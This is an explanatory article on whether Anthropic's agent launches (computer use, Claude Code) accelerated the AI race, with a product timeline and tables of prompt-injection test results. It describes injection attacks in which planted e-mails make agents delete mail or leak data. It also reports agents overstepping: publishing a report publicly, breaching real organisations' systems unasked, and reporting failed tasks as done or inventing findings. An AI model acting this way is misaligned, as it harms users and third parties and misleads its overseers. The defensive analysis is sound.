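# Safety-focused AI labs that launch agent products, and whether they speed up the race

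## What safety-focused labs, agent products and an AI race are

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021 because they expected AI to become very powerful, perhaps within a decade, and were not confident that this would go well. In October 2024 the company released computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Claude Code, which edits and runs software on a developer's own machine, followed in February 2025. Both are agent products, meaning released systems in which a model uses tools to act over many steps rather than only answering. Many rivals had nothing comparable on the market yet. Anthropic thus helped to open the market for AI that acts on its own, and people who share its worries about AI disagree about whether that was wise.

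### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot takes in text and gives back text. If a developer's tests (small checks that a program behaves as it should) start to fail, a chatbot can suggest a cause and write corrected code. The developer then has to paste the code into the right file, run the tests again and, if they still fail, copy the new error message back into the chat.

An agent passes information between the model and its tools without the user having to do it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, puts the user's request into a prompt along with a list of tools. The model only produces text, which is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to run. The harness runs any requested command, adds the result to the prompt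 and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a message with no tool call.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* follows the request "fix the failing tests" through such a loop:

1. The model requests a run of the tests. The harness runs them and adds the error output to the prompt.
2. Given those errors, the model requests a search for the relevant source files and then reads them.
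3. The model requests an edit, and the harness changes the file on the developer's disk.
4. The model requests another run of the tests. If they pass, it writes a closing message; if they fail, the new errors go into the prompt and the loop continues.

The developer typed four words and got back a changed program. Bolin notes that longer jobs can involve hundreds of tool calls for a single request, and that every result makes the prompt longer. A model can process only so much text at once, so the harness eventually replaces older material with a summary. Anthropic warns that this can lose detailed instructions from early in a session, which matters if one of them was to leave something alone.

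Computer use works the same way with different tools. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, Claude looks at a screenshot, works out how many pixels the cursor has to move, clicks or types, and then looks at the next screenshot. Platformer's *The AI agents have arrived* quotes an early tester, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who asked Claude for a high-school lesson plan on *The Great Gatsby*. Claude downloaded the book, looked up existing lesson plans, opened a spreadsheet, filled in a draft and revised it against American school standards while Mollick did other things. Mollick found no obvious errors, but he was not ready to delegate work to the agent routinely.

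An agent's mistake may take effect before anybody reads about it, whereas a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until somebody acts on it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt.

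### Permission prompts, sandboxes and prompt injection

The simplest safeguard is a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. In the test-fixing job, Claude Code's manual mode would wait for the developer's approval before making the edit and before running most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic reported that by 2026 users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks, because most prompts concern harmless commands that an attentive user would also approve. The same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, although people reject plans for reasons of taste as well as safety. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default on several of its subscriptions,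 with a separate model allowing or blocking actions in place of a person. Codex has an equivalent called Auto-review.

A sandbox is a technical boundary that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. The operating system enforces it, so it works even when nobody is watching and regardless of what the model outputs. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes this boundary from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. A useful sandbox has to restrict both files and network access. An agent with unrestricted network access could send a developer's login keys to a stranger, and one with unrestricted file access could alter the system to gain network access. Agents need to ask for permission less often inside a sandbox, and in Anthropic's own use the number of permission prompts fell by 84%. Coverage differs between products. Codex confines local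 commands by default and starts with network access off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In Claude Code, as Anthropic documented it in the spring of 2026, users had to switch the sandbox on, and it covered only commands typed into the command line. Computer use ran outside it, on the user's real desktop.

These limits matter most against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads in order to turn the agent against its user's wishes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who has a model score job applications, and an applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. The attack can do more harm when the target is an agent. *Understanding prompt injections* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks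 an agent to answer the night's e-mail, where one message tricks it into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker. This can work because the harness puts each tool result into the same prompt as the user's request, and a language model, which predicts the next fragment of text from everything before it, has no built-in way to tell an instruction from data. David C therefore thinks the problem may never have a complete fix, and advises designers to restrict what a deceived system could do.

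Defences have still improved. In July 2026 the testing firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running with the automated reviewer. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, 5.83% succeeded. Anthropic commissioned the test, and the attacks were tuned against an older Claude model, so the result measures resistance to a fixed set of attacks. An attacker who can keep adapting to the target model is harder to stop.

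### Which companies count as safety-focused labs

A safety-focused lab is a developer of advanced AI that gives reducing the technology's risks as a main reason for existing. This definition depends on the company's stated purpose and not on its safety record, which covers whether its products are safe, whether it keeps its promises and whether the world is better off for its existence. If the definition required a good record, a lab that sped up a dangerous race would no longer count as safety-focused, so no safety-focused lab could ever be found to have done so.

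Anthropic is a clear example of a safety-focused lab. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that a major reason the company exists is the need for safety research on frontier systems, meaning the most capable that exist at a given time. It argues that some dangers may appear only in models near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It also concedes that safety research might hasten the deployment of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. In *Anthropic*, a page of reading notes on the essay, Matuschak objected that it left out the incentives of founders, funders and employees, which would all favour acceleration, and did not discuss how other labs would respond to Anthropic's actions. These objections concern likely conduct, so Anthropic can fully meet the definition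 of a safety-focused lab and still be open to them.

OpenAI is a less clear case. It started in 2015 as a non-profit with the aim of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and in its 2018 charter it committed to research on making such systems safe and warned of a race that would leave too little time for precautions. The wording puts benefit ahead of risk reduction, but safety was plainly part of the founding purpose, so OpenAI qualifies, at least as it was founded. Anyone who describes Anthropic as a careful lab among careless rivals therefore has to argue from the companies' records, because their mission statements don't establish that difference. OpenAI's history is also an awkward precedent for Anthropic. Olson (2026), in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, describes Anthropic as founded to be more safety-conscious than OpenAI, and accuses it of clinging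 to that mission while it builds ever more powerful agents.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in 2024 with "one goal and one product", a safe AI far beyond human ability. The company planned to sell nothing before then, and its business model was meant to protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. SSI shows that a safety mission does not by itself require agent products. But it is a poor example of restraint in general, because it also said it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Its plan to sell nothing in the meantime may not last. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that the company, which had raised $7 billion, could be about to unveil a product.

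### What it means to speed up a race

Anthropic itself warned in 2023 that rapid progress might set off competitive races that lead companies or nations to deploy AI systems they have no good reason to trust. A race leaves less time, especially for learning how to make the systems reliable. Race acceleration means that rivals build or release more capable systems sooner than they would have without a given launch.

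Much commercial activity falls outside that definition. If a competitor responds to a launch by cutting prices or copying a menu, but releases its next model when it would have anyway, that is ordinary competition. Faster adoption alone doesn't meet the definition either, since a good product can bring agents to millions of new users without changing any rival's release date. Adoption may later contribute to acceleration, through revenue that pays for larger models or demand that attracts investors, but that is a further causal step that needs its own evidence.

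Acceleration is hardest to separate from progress that would have happened anyway. When Anthropic released computer use, Platformer counted the company as one of dozens working on agents. Microsoft announced ten automations for its business software that same day, Asana released its own version of agents, and Salesforce's were due the following week. None of these companies can have built its product in response to an announcement made that morning. But their products don't show when another company would have released a general-purpose model that operates a whole computer, the feature that Platformer thought made Anthropic's agent stand out.

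Judging a launch therefore requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without it. If a rival released its product on date *R*, and would have released it on date *C* had the launch never taken place, then the launch accelerated that rival by *C* − *R*. Only *R* is on the public record. For example, OpenAI first released the command-line version of Codex in April 2025, two months after Claude Code. If OpenAI would have released it that April anyway, the acceleration was zero, and if it would otherwise have waited until October, the acceleration was six months. The figure could even be negative, if a strong competing product persuaded a company to delay its own to improve it. Evidence about *C*, such as plans that predate the launch or testimony from people who set the schedule, can narrow the range.

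Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. The implicit theory is that releasing a model well ahead of the best public systems pushes rivals to speed up much more than releasing one close to them.

The same test applies to a launch's possible benefits. The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex use the same operating-system tools, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and both companies give approval fatigue as a reason for having one. One team may have learned from the other, or both may have chosen the same tools independently because they had the same problem. If they chose independently, neither company deserves credit for the other's safeguard.

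Supporters of Anthropic's launches argue that capable agents were coming anyway, and that a careful developer must be among the first to release them to shape how the whole industry builds them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this strategy a "race to the top". Critics argue that the launches pushed competitors to move faster and made unsupervised agents seem normal, and that Anthropic's stated purpose reduces neither effect.

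## Who released computer use and coding agents first

Both sides assume that Anthropic was early. A company that follows others is unlikely to set the pattern for its industry, and a launch can't have hurried a rival that had already released its own product.

Whether Anthropic was early depends on what counts as being first. A company can be the first to demonstrate a system without giving outsiders access, the first to release one that developers can build on, the first to offer a consumer product that requires no coding, or the first to win wide use, sometimes long after another company did the rest.

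### Computer use before Anthropic

The idea of an agent that operates a computer through its screen predates Anthropic's release by almost eight years. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) introduced a training platform on which an agent watched the pixels of a remote desktop and sent back keyboard and mouse commands. Most of its thousand environments were games, but there were also 80 small browser exercises, ranging from clicking a particular button to answering a contact in a mock e-mail program. A more realistic task gave the agent flight details and had it search a booking site. The credits include Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Tom Brown, who later co-founded Anthropic.

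*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) extended the browser work to tasks on the open internet. Its agents performed far worse than people, but OpenAI kept the idea. According to The Decoder, Casey Chu, who worked on the ChatGPT agent that OpenAI released in 2025, traced that project back to about 2017 and said its computer-use part was code-named "World of Bits 2".

Early agents lacked general knowledge of what websites and spreadsheets were for, which large language models could supply by 2022. *ACT-1* (2022), from the startup Adept, showed a model clicking, typing and scrolling in the Chrome browser. A user typed one sentence, and the model carried out a task in Salesforce, a customer management program, that might otherwise have taken ten or more clicks. Adept called this a capability preview and sped up the videos because the model was slow. ACT-1 received a custom rendering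 of each web page and chose among the buttons and fields on it, so it could act only inside a browser.

That same month the technology investor Nat Friedman published natbot, a short program that passed a description of a web page's structure to OpenAI's GPT-3 and let the user steer the browser by chatting. Simon Willison, a programmer who has followed these tools closely, called it an "extremely devious hack" in his note *nat/natbot* (2022). Developers could therefore use a language model to drive a browser, at least crudely, two years before Anthropic offered anything similar.

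### The public beta of October 2024

Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) claims that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first frontier model to offer computer use in public beta. This fairly narrow claim looks right, though natbot would be a counterexample if it omitted "frontier", and ACT-1 would be one if it omitted "public beta".

Developers had to supply the computer that the model controlled, as Willison (2024) explained in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* on the day of the launch. The developer's own program had to take the screenshots and carry out the clicks. Anthropic published sample code that set up a Linux desktop in a container, which keeps the agent's programs separate from the rest of the developer's machine. The model's main advance was that it could return the coordinates where the mouse should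 click. Earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could look at a screenshot but could not reliably locate that point.

Anthropic had trained this skill on just a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, with no internet access. Its researchers were surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software. In Willison's first tests, Claude searched a website, compiled and ran two small programs, installed a missing video tool and failed to solve a Sudoku. The security researcher Johann Rehberger soon showed that a written request on a web page was enough to get Claude to download and launch a file.

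The beta was open to developers through Anthropic's programming interface (API) and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agents, lists no restrictions on customers in its entry *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*. The entry also describes the system as a language model without scaffolding, meaning Anthropic had not built a finished agent around it. A few companies, including Asana, Canva, DoorDash and Replit, had early access. Replit was using it to check apps while its own coding agent was still building them.

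Anthropic admitted that the beta worked badly. OSWorld tests models on everyday tasks on a full desktop, such as downloading the remaining slides of a course into an open folder without renaming them. Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks from screenshots alone, while the next-best system completed just under 8% and people about 72%. With more steps per task, Claude completed 22.0%. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* gives 95% confidence intervals of 11.3–18.5% and 17.8–26.2% for Claude's two scores, so the lead over the next-best system was probably real.

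Claude had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming. Because it saw a series of still pictures, it could miss a notification that appeared briefly between two of them. While Anthropic was filming demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped one recording and lost the footage. In another, it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

### Mariner, Operator and the scores since

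Google showed Project Mariner on 11 December 2024, seven weeks after Anthropic's beta. Mariner was a research prototype that worked through a Chrome extension, and only selected testers could use it. According to Pichai's *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, it could type, scroll or click only in the browser tab the user had open, and it asked for confirmation before steps such as a purchase. It scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, a test of tasks on live websites. Cuthbertson (2024) reported in *Google's latest AI will change the way we use the internet forever* that the project was earlier called Project Jarvis internally. Google almost certainly started work before Anthropic's announcement, because seven weeks is very little time to build and test such a system, but it may have unveiled Mariner sooner in response.

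OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025. Customers typed a request on a website and Operator carried it out in a browser, so they did not have to write code or set up a computer. It was the first computer-use agent from a large lab that ordinary subscribers could use, although OpenAI initially offered it only to Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI wrote in its *Operator System Card* (2025) that it started with a limited group so that it could closely monitor real use.

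OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports that the model behind Operator also took the lead on OSWorld, scoring 38.1% to Claude's 22.0%. The 22.0% figure is a fairer comparison than Claude's better-known 14.9%, because both companies' models scored higher when they could take more steps. On WebVoyager, where most tasks are simple, OpenAI's model scored 87%. Its reliability varied widely by task. In OpenAI's trials, it created a shopping list in a to-do program ten times out of ten but found a suitable townhouse on a property site only three times out of ten.

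Anthropic released computer use three months before OpenAI did. Anthropic offered it to developers as a component and had no consumer version for a long time, while OpenAI sold a finished service before giving developers access.

By 2026 the leading models had passed the human score on OSWorld. In June, R&D World (2026) collected scores from the companies' own documents: 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These scores are from a revised version of the test, described in XLANG's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, so the rise from 14.9% to 85.0% is not an exact measure of progress, but it is far too large for the revision to explain.

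The lead has since changed again. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the world's best at computer use. The announcement reports a score of 72.6% on the newer OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for the previous model. Results on this test are hard to compare across sources because some, such as Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), give credit for partly finished tasks. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, supports OpenAI's claim despite running an agent on Claude, and found Astra a generation ahead at using a computer.

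There may be no room left for either company to lead on routine office work. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) tested agents on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, and models from both companies scored 98% using only screenshots. They failed mostly because they misread the screen, and they usually reported the failed work as done. The top models did slightly better, at a half to a third of the cost, when they could use code instead of the browser. Coding agents mostly avoid the indirect method of clicking through programs made for people.

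### Coding agents before and after Claude Code

*Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) presented a coding agent from the startup Cognition in March 2024, almost a year before Anthropic's Claude Code. Devin had a command line, a code editor and a browser inside its own sandboxed environment. According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), it resolved 13.86% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test built from problems that people had reported in real software projects. That was far above the previous best for a system working without help.

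Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, came closer to what Claude Code would later do. Its changelog for 24 November, *New Composer UI, Agent, Commit Messages* (2024), lists an early version of an agent that could find relevant files on its own and use the command line. Three weeks later, Cursor (2024) added an optional "Yolo Mode" in which the agent ran commands without asking. Google also announced Jules, an experimental coding agent, that December. By the end of 2024, developers could already buy an agent that edited their code, ran commands and read the results.

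Some of these products depended on Anthropic's models. Replit was using Claude in its agent by October 2024, and Cursor and Cognition were both testing new versions of Claude before release. Anthropic therefore supplied models to the coding agent market before it had its own agent to sell. Its influence on that market began before Claude Code's release and is harder to date.

Anthropic released Claude Code on 24 February 2025 as a limited research preview. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* calls it the company's first agentic coding tool. It could edit code, run tests and send changes to GitHub, the site where many developers keep their projects. In early testing, it completed some tasks in one pass that would normally take a person 45 minutes or more. Anthropic wanted to see how developers used it in order to improve later models.

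Claude Code's main novelty was that it ran in the command line on the developer's own machine and used the files and programs already there. Devin had a separate environment, and Cursor's agent was part of Cursor's editor. The Anthropic engineer Erik Schluntz, quoted in DevClass' *Anthropic previews Claude Code*, pointed out that working in the command line let developers use Claude Code with any editor, or on a server. Most engineers at Anthropic ran it alongside an editor such as Cursor.

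Claude Code had a precedent in Aider, an open-source program from 2023 that edited a developer's local files from the command line. Unlike Aider, Claude Code came from a leading lab that had also made the underlying model.

The other large labs soon released similar tools. OpenAI released Codex CLI (command-line interface) on 16 April 2025, 51 days after Claude Code. Willison (2025) remarked in *openai/codex* that it looked like OpenAI's version of Claude Code. Unlike Claude Code, it was open source, and Kahn (2025) noted in *OpenAI debuts new 'reasoning' models and coding agent* that OpenAI had not introduced a significant open-source tool since 2019. Anthropic opened Claude Code to everyone in May.

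Google followed on 25 June with Gemini CLI, which was also open source and gave individuals 1,000 free model requests a day (Mullen and Salva, 2025).

### Anthropic's later products

Anthropic was slower than OpenAI to bring computer use to people who don't program. In August 2025 it began testing Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude act in the user's browser, with a thousand subscribers. That was seven months after Operator and a month after ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator. In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, which works like Claude Code but is meant for office tasks. The user gives Claude access to a folder, and Claude reads, edits and creates files in it.

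The two lines of products then merged. Claude can now operate the user's desktop from Cowork and Claude Code, and VibeCodeHQ, a developer blog, describes a companion feature that asks for approval by phone before any destructive action. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, describes a similar range, with coding and computer use available through Codex and ChatGPT Work.

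| Date | Product | Who could use it | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | OpenAI Universe | Researchers | Training agents through pixels, keyboard and mouse |
| September 2022 | Adept ACT-1 | Nobody outside; a demonstration | A large model acting in a browser |
| March 2024 | Cognition Devin | Early customers | A coding agent with its own remote environment |
| 22 October 2024 | **Anthropic computer use** | Developers, in public beta | A frontier model operating a whole desktop |
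| 24 November 2024 | Cursor's agent | Users of the Cursor editor | An agent inside a popular code editor |
| 11 December 2024 | Google Project Mariner | Selected testers | Google's browser agent |
| 23 January 2025 | OpenAI Operator | Pro subscribers in the US | Computer use without programming |
| 24 February 2025 | **Anthropic Claude Code** | Developers, in a limited preview | A leading lab's own agent in the command line |
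| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI Codex CLI | Any developer | An open-source counterpart |
| May 2025 | **Anthropic Claude Code** | Any developer | General release |
| 25 June 2025 | Google Gemini CLI | Any developer | A large free allowance |
| July 2025 | OpenAI ChatGPT agent | Paying subscribers | Operator's abilities inside ChatGPT |
| August 2025 | **Anthropic Claude for Chrome** | A thousand subscribers | Claude acting in the user's own browser |
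| January 2026 | **Anthropic Cowork** | Subscribers with a Mac | File-based agent work for non-programmers |

### Where Anthropic led

Anthropic's best claim to being first is in computer use, which it released to developers before any other large lab did. Its release could also do something that earlier browser tools could not. Cursor's coding agent reached developers three months before Claude Code, so in coding agents Anthropic was only the first large lab to release its own command-line agent. Others had demonstrated both technologies before Anthropic did.

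OpenAI's Operator reached subscribers long before Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, so Anthropic did not have the first consumer product in computer use either. The distinction between a developer release and a consumer product hardly applies to coding agents, because their customers are developers.

Wide use is the hardest to judge. Cursor launched in 2023 and, according to Bloomberg's *AI Coding Leader Cursor Says New Agent Fields Tougher Tasks* (2025), caught on quickly with professional developers, though at first it was an AI-assisted editor rather than an agent. Among command-line agents, Claude Code seems to have been the first to be widely used. Willison writes in *Gemini CLI* (2025) that he had expected such tools to stay niche until he heard from many people who were spending hundreds of dollars a month on Claude Code. This is one well-placed observer's impression, not a count of users,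 but it dates from June 2025, when Codex CLI was two months old and Gemini CLI had just come out. No computer-use product had a similar early lead, because the 2024 beta was too unreliable for much everyday work, and by the time the technology was good enough, several companies had it.

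## The argument for releasing agents while the stakes are low

When Anthropic released computer use, the feature failed at most of its test tasks, and the company already knew that text on a web page could hijack it. Waiting would have been the obvious course. Anthropic argued on launch day that waiting was probably worse, because the skill would then make its first appearance in a model "with much more serious risks". The argument has four steps, though Anthropic did not number them:

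1. Agents that operate computers will come.
2. Their faults show only in use, when real people give them real tasks.
3. A fault in a weak model does less harm than the same fault in a strong one.
4. A developer should therefore release such agents before its models are dangerous, and learn to fix them while mistakes are cheap.

Anthropic used its Responsible Scaling Policy to separate weak models from dangerous ones. AI Safety Level 2 is the policy's tier for models that, in Anthropic's judgement, need no stronger safeguards than the company already had in 2024. Anthropic tested the new Claude with computer use and kept it at Level 2, reasoning that the feature mainly made the model's existing skills easier to apply. Levels 3 and 4 are for models that present catastrophic risks, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. "Low stakes" therefore meant that a catastrophe was unlikely,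 though a Level 2 agent could still delete a user's inbox or expose a bank password to theft.

The low-stakes period was short. On 22 May 2025, seven months after the computer use launch, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 safeguards as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help with such weapons. It opened Claude Code to everyone the same day. So the October argument covers computer use and the first preview of Claude Code, but not later agents that run on Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic gave another reason for the browser extension it began testing that August. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* attributes the urgency to other companies' browser agents, which were "already emerging".

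The 2024 post assumes that computer-using agents will come. It compares releasing now with releasing later, but doesn't consider not releasing at all. The assumption was a reasonable forecast about the industry. In the week after the launch, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Google were betting on the same kind of agent. The forecast gives some reason for Anthropic to release early if it was going to build an agent, but doesn't show that it had to build one. The rest of the argument depends on the two claims about faults and harm, and there is now enough evidence to test both.

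### Does prompt injection show up only in use?

Researchers had known about prompt injection since the days of GPT-3, and Anthropic's own safety team named it in the launch post, so the claim that faults show only in use is, taken literally, false for this attack. It is more plausible that labs know the attack exists but not which forms of it will work against real users. Anthropic made this argument for the Chrome pilot, saying that internal tests could not reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit and the ways malicious content appears on those sites.

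The pilot is a good test because Anthropic published attack success rates with and without its new safeguards. Its testers ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, with Claude in an "autonomous mode" that skipped most requests for approval. Without the safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an e-mail posing as a message from the user's employer asked for a mailbox clean-up and said no further confirmation was necessary. Claude then deleted the user's e-mails. The safeguards reduced the success rate to 11.2%, lower than for the existing computer use feature. On a smaller set of four browser-specific attack types, such as instructions in invisible form fields, they reduced it from 35.7% to zero.

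All of these numbers predate the pilot with a thousand subscribers. Anthropic achieved the drop from 23.6% to 11.2% in its own laboratory. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such a tool could be a good idea without fully reliable protection. But the extension asked before risky actions by default, and Anthropic kept it off financial sites, so the pilot's users faced less danger than the figure suggests.

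Three months later Anthropic opened the extension to all subscribers on its Max plan and published a second set of results. This time the attacker was an automated program that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Sonnet 4 with the safeguards from the pilot, 10.7% of attacks succeeded. Changing only the model, to the newer Opus 4.5, lowered the rate to 7.6%. Changing only the safeguards lowered it to 2.0%, and changing both lowered it to 1.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from better safeguards, chiefly classifiers, which are separate models that scan incoming content for signs of an attack.

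A harder test later showed how much those figures depended on the attacks used. By the time the extension became available to all paying customers in 2026, Anthropic had retired its original evaluation because no attack in it succeeded against its three newest models, even without the extra safeguards. The replacement used stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, these attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 17.6% of cases without safeguards and 16.7% with the best ones available in November 2025, so the safeguards hardly helped. Against Opus 5, they succeeded in 3.8% of cases without safeguards and in none with the current ones, which include a check on each action before Claude takes it. With the same safeguards, they succeeded against Claude Fable 5 in 0.3% of cases, all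 of them low severity according to Anthropic.

| Published | Test | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Claude for Chrome pilot | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| May 2026 | 129 browser environments | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| 2026, at general release | Stronger attacks from red-teamers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
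| 2026, at general release | Stronger attacks from red-teamers | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

The tests differ, so the columns do not show a trend. The May 2026 row, which VentureBeat took from Anthropic's documentation, looks worse only because the attacks were harder. Anthropic reports a rate below 0.08% for the same model on an internal test that combines known techniques.

The number of attempts also matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time. The lower observed rate suggests that some scenarios resisted every attempt while others eventually gave way, and an attacker needs only the scenarios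 that give way. Newer models resist repeated attacks better. In a Gray Swan test described in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

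Laboratory testing seems to have produced most of these gains. In November 2025 Anthropic credited training on simulated web pages, improved classifiers and its internal red team, and did not mention any attack discovered by the pilot's users. By 2026 it was training Claude on a library of attacks drawn from its own automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use. Release therefore contributed something, but Anthropic hasn't published how much. The outside red-teamers supplied the attacks that exposed the weakness of the November safeguards.

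OpenAI's experience also favours laboratory testing. For the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, it trained a model to invent prompt injection attacks, try them on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's reasoning and try again. In one case, a planted e-mail led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI reported in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the program found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports, and that it led to a security update before anyone had used them in the wild. Outside attackers can't read the agent's private reasoning, so the developer has an advantage that does not depend on having customers. However, Atlas was already on the market, and OpenAI also planned to feed attacks it observed in real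 use into the same process. It still thought prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and Nolan (2025) noted in Fortune that this raises the question of whether agents can ever work safely across the open web.

A company is likely to learn little about determined attackers from a careful pilot. Anthropic chose a thousand trusted users, advised them to start with sites they trusted and told them to avoid financial, legal and medical ones. Few criminals would bother to write attacks for such a small, cautious group. A company can use such a pilot to learn what people ask for, what mistakes the agent makes and which warnings people ignore. But to learn what determined attackers will do, it has to offer them a target worth their time, which raises the stakes.

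### What criminals and spies did with Claude Code

In the misuse cases of 2025 the user was the attacker, and the victims were organisations that had never agreed to test anything.

Anthropic's August 2025 threat intelligence report described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a classifier to catch similar activity and passed technical details to the authorities.

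The November report described an espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a handful of decisions per campaign. Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, and over ten days it banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

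Both cases did serious harm to third parties, though neither was a catastrophe in the sense of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Still, the claim that weaker models do less damage than stronger ones holds up well. The October 2024 model had trouble even scrolling. Even in the espionage campaign, Claude hindered the attackers by overstating its findings and sometimes inventing them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests, though nobody had asked them to attack those organisations. As models grew more capable, both their misuse and their mistakes did more harm.

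The fact that weak models do less harm is an incomplete argument for releasing early, because a released product doesn't stay weak. Anthropic first offered Claude Code in February 2025 with one model and then put stronger ones into the same tool. By the summer, people who had learned to use it while the stakes were low, including criminals, had better models. The October argument justifies the first release, but each later upgrade raises the stakes again and needs its own justification, such as evidence that safeguards improved at least as fast as the model.

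That evidence is mixed on misuse. Both campaigns ended because Anthropic was monitoring real accounts, and a persistent attacker's work is hard to reproduce in a laboratory, so misuse supports the claim that faults show in use better than prompt injection did. The second investigation began only weeks after the first report, which may mean that Anthropic was getting better at detecting such activity or that there was more of it. Refusals did not show a matching improvement. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent in Claude Code and computer use settings, without the additional safeguards it applies in production, the model refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model it evaluated. Opus 5.5 was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work, and the two results probably have a common cause. Anthropic relies on its outer safeguards to compensate for the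 low refusal rate.

It is also uncertain how much of the harm to attribute to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Code. By the summer of 2025 an attacker could have used Codex CLI, Gemini CLI or an open-source agent instead. OpenAI or Google would then have had to notice the misuse, and nobody monitors an open-source agent running on a private machine. But the attackers chose Claude Code when these alternatives were available, presumably because it worked better for them.

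### OpenAI's delay of Operator

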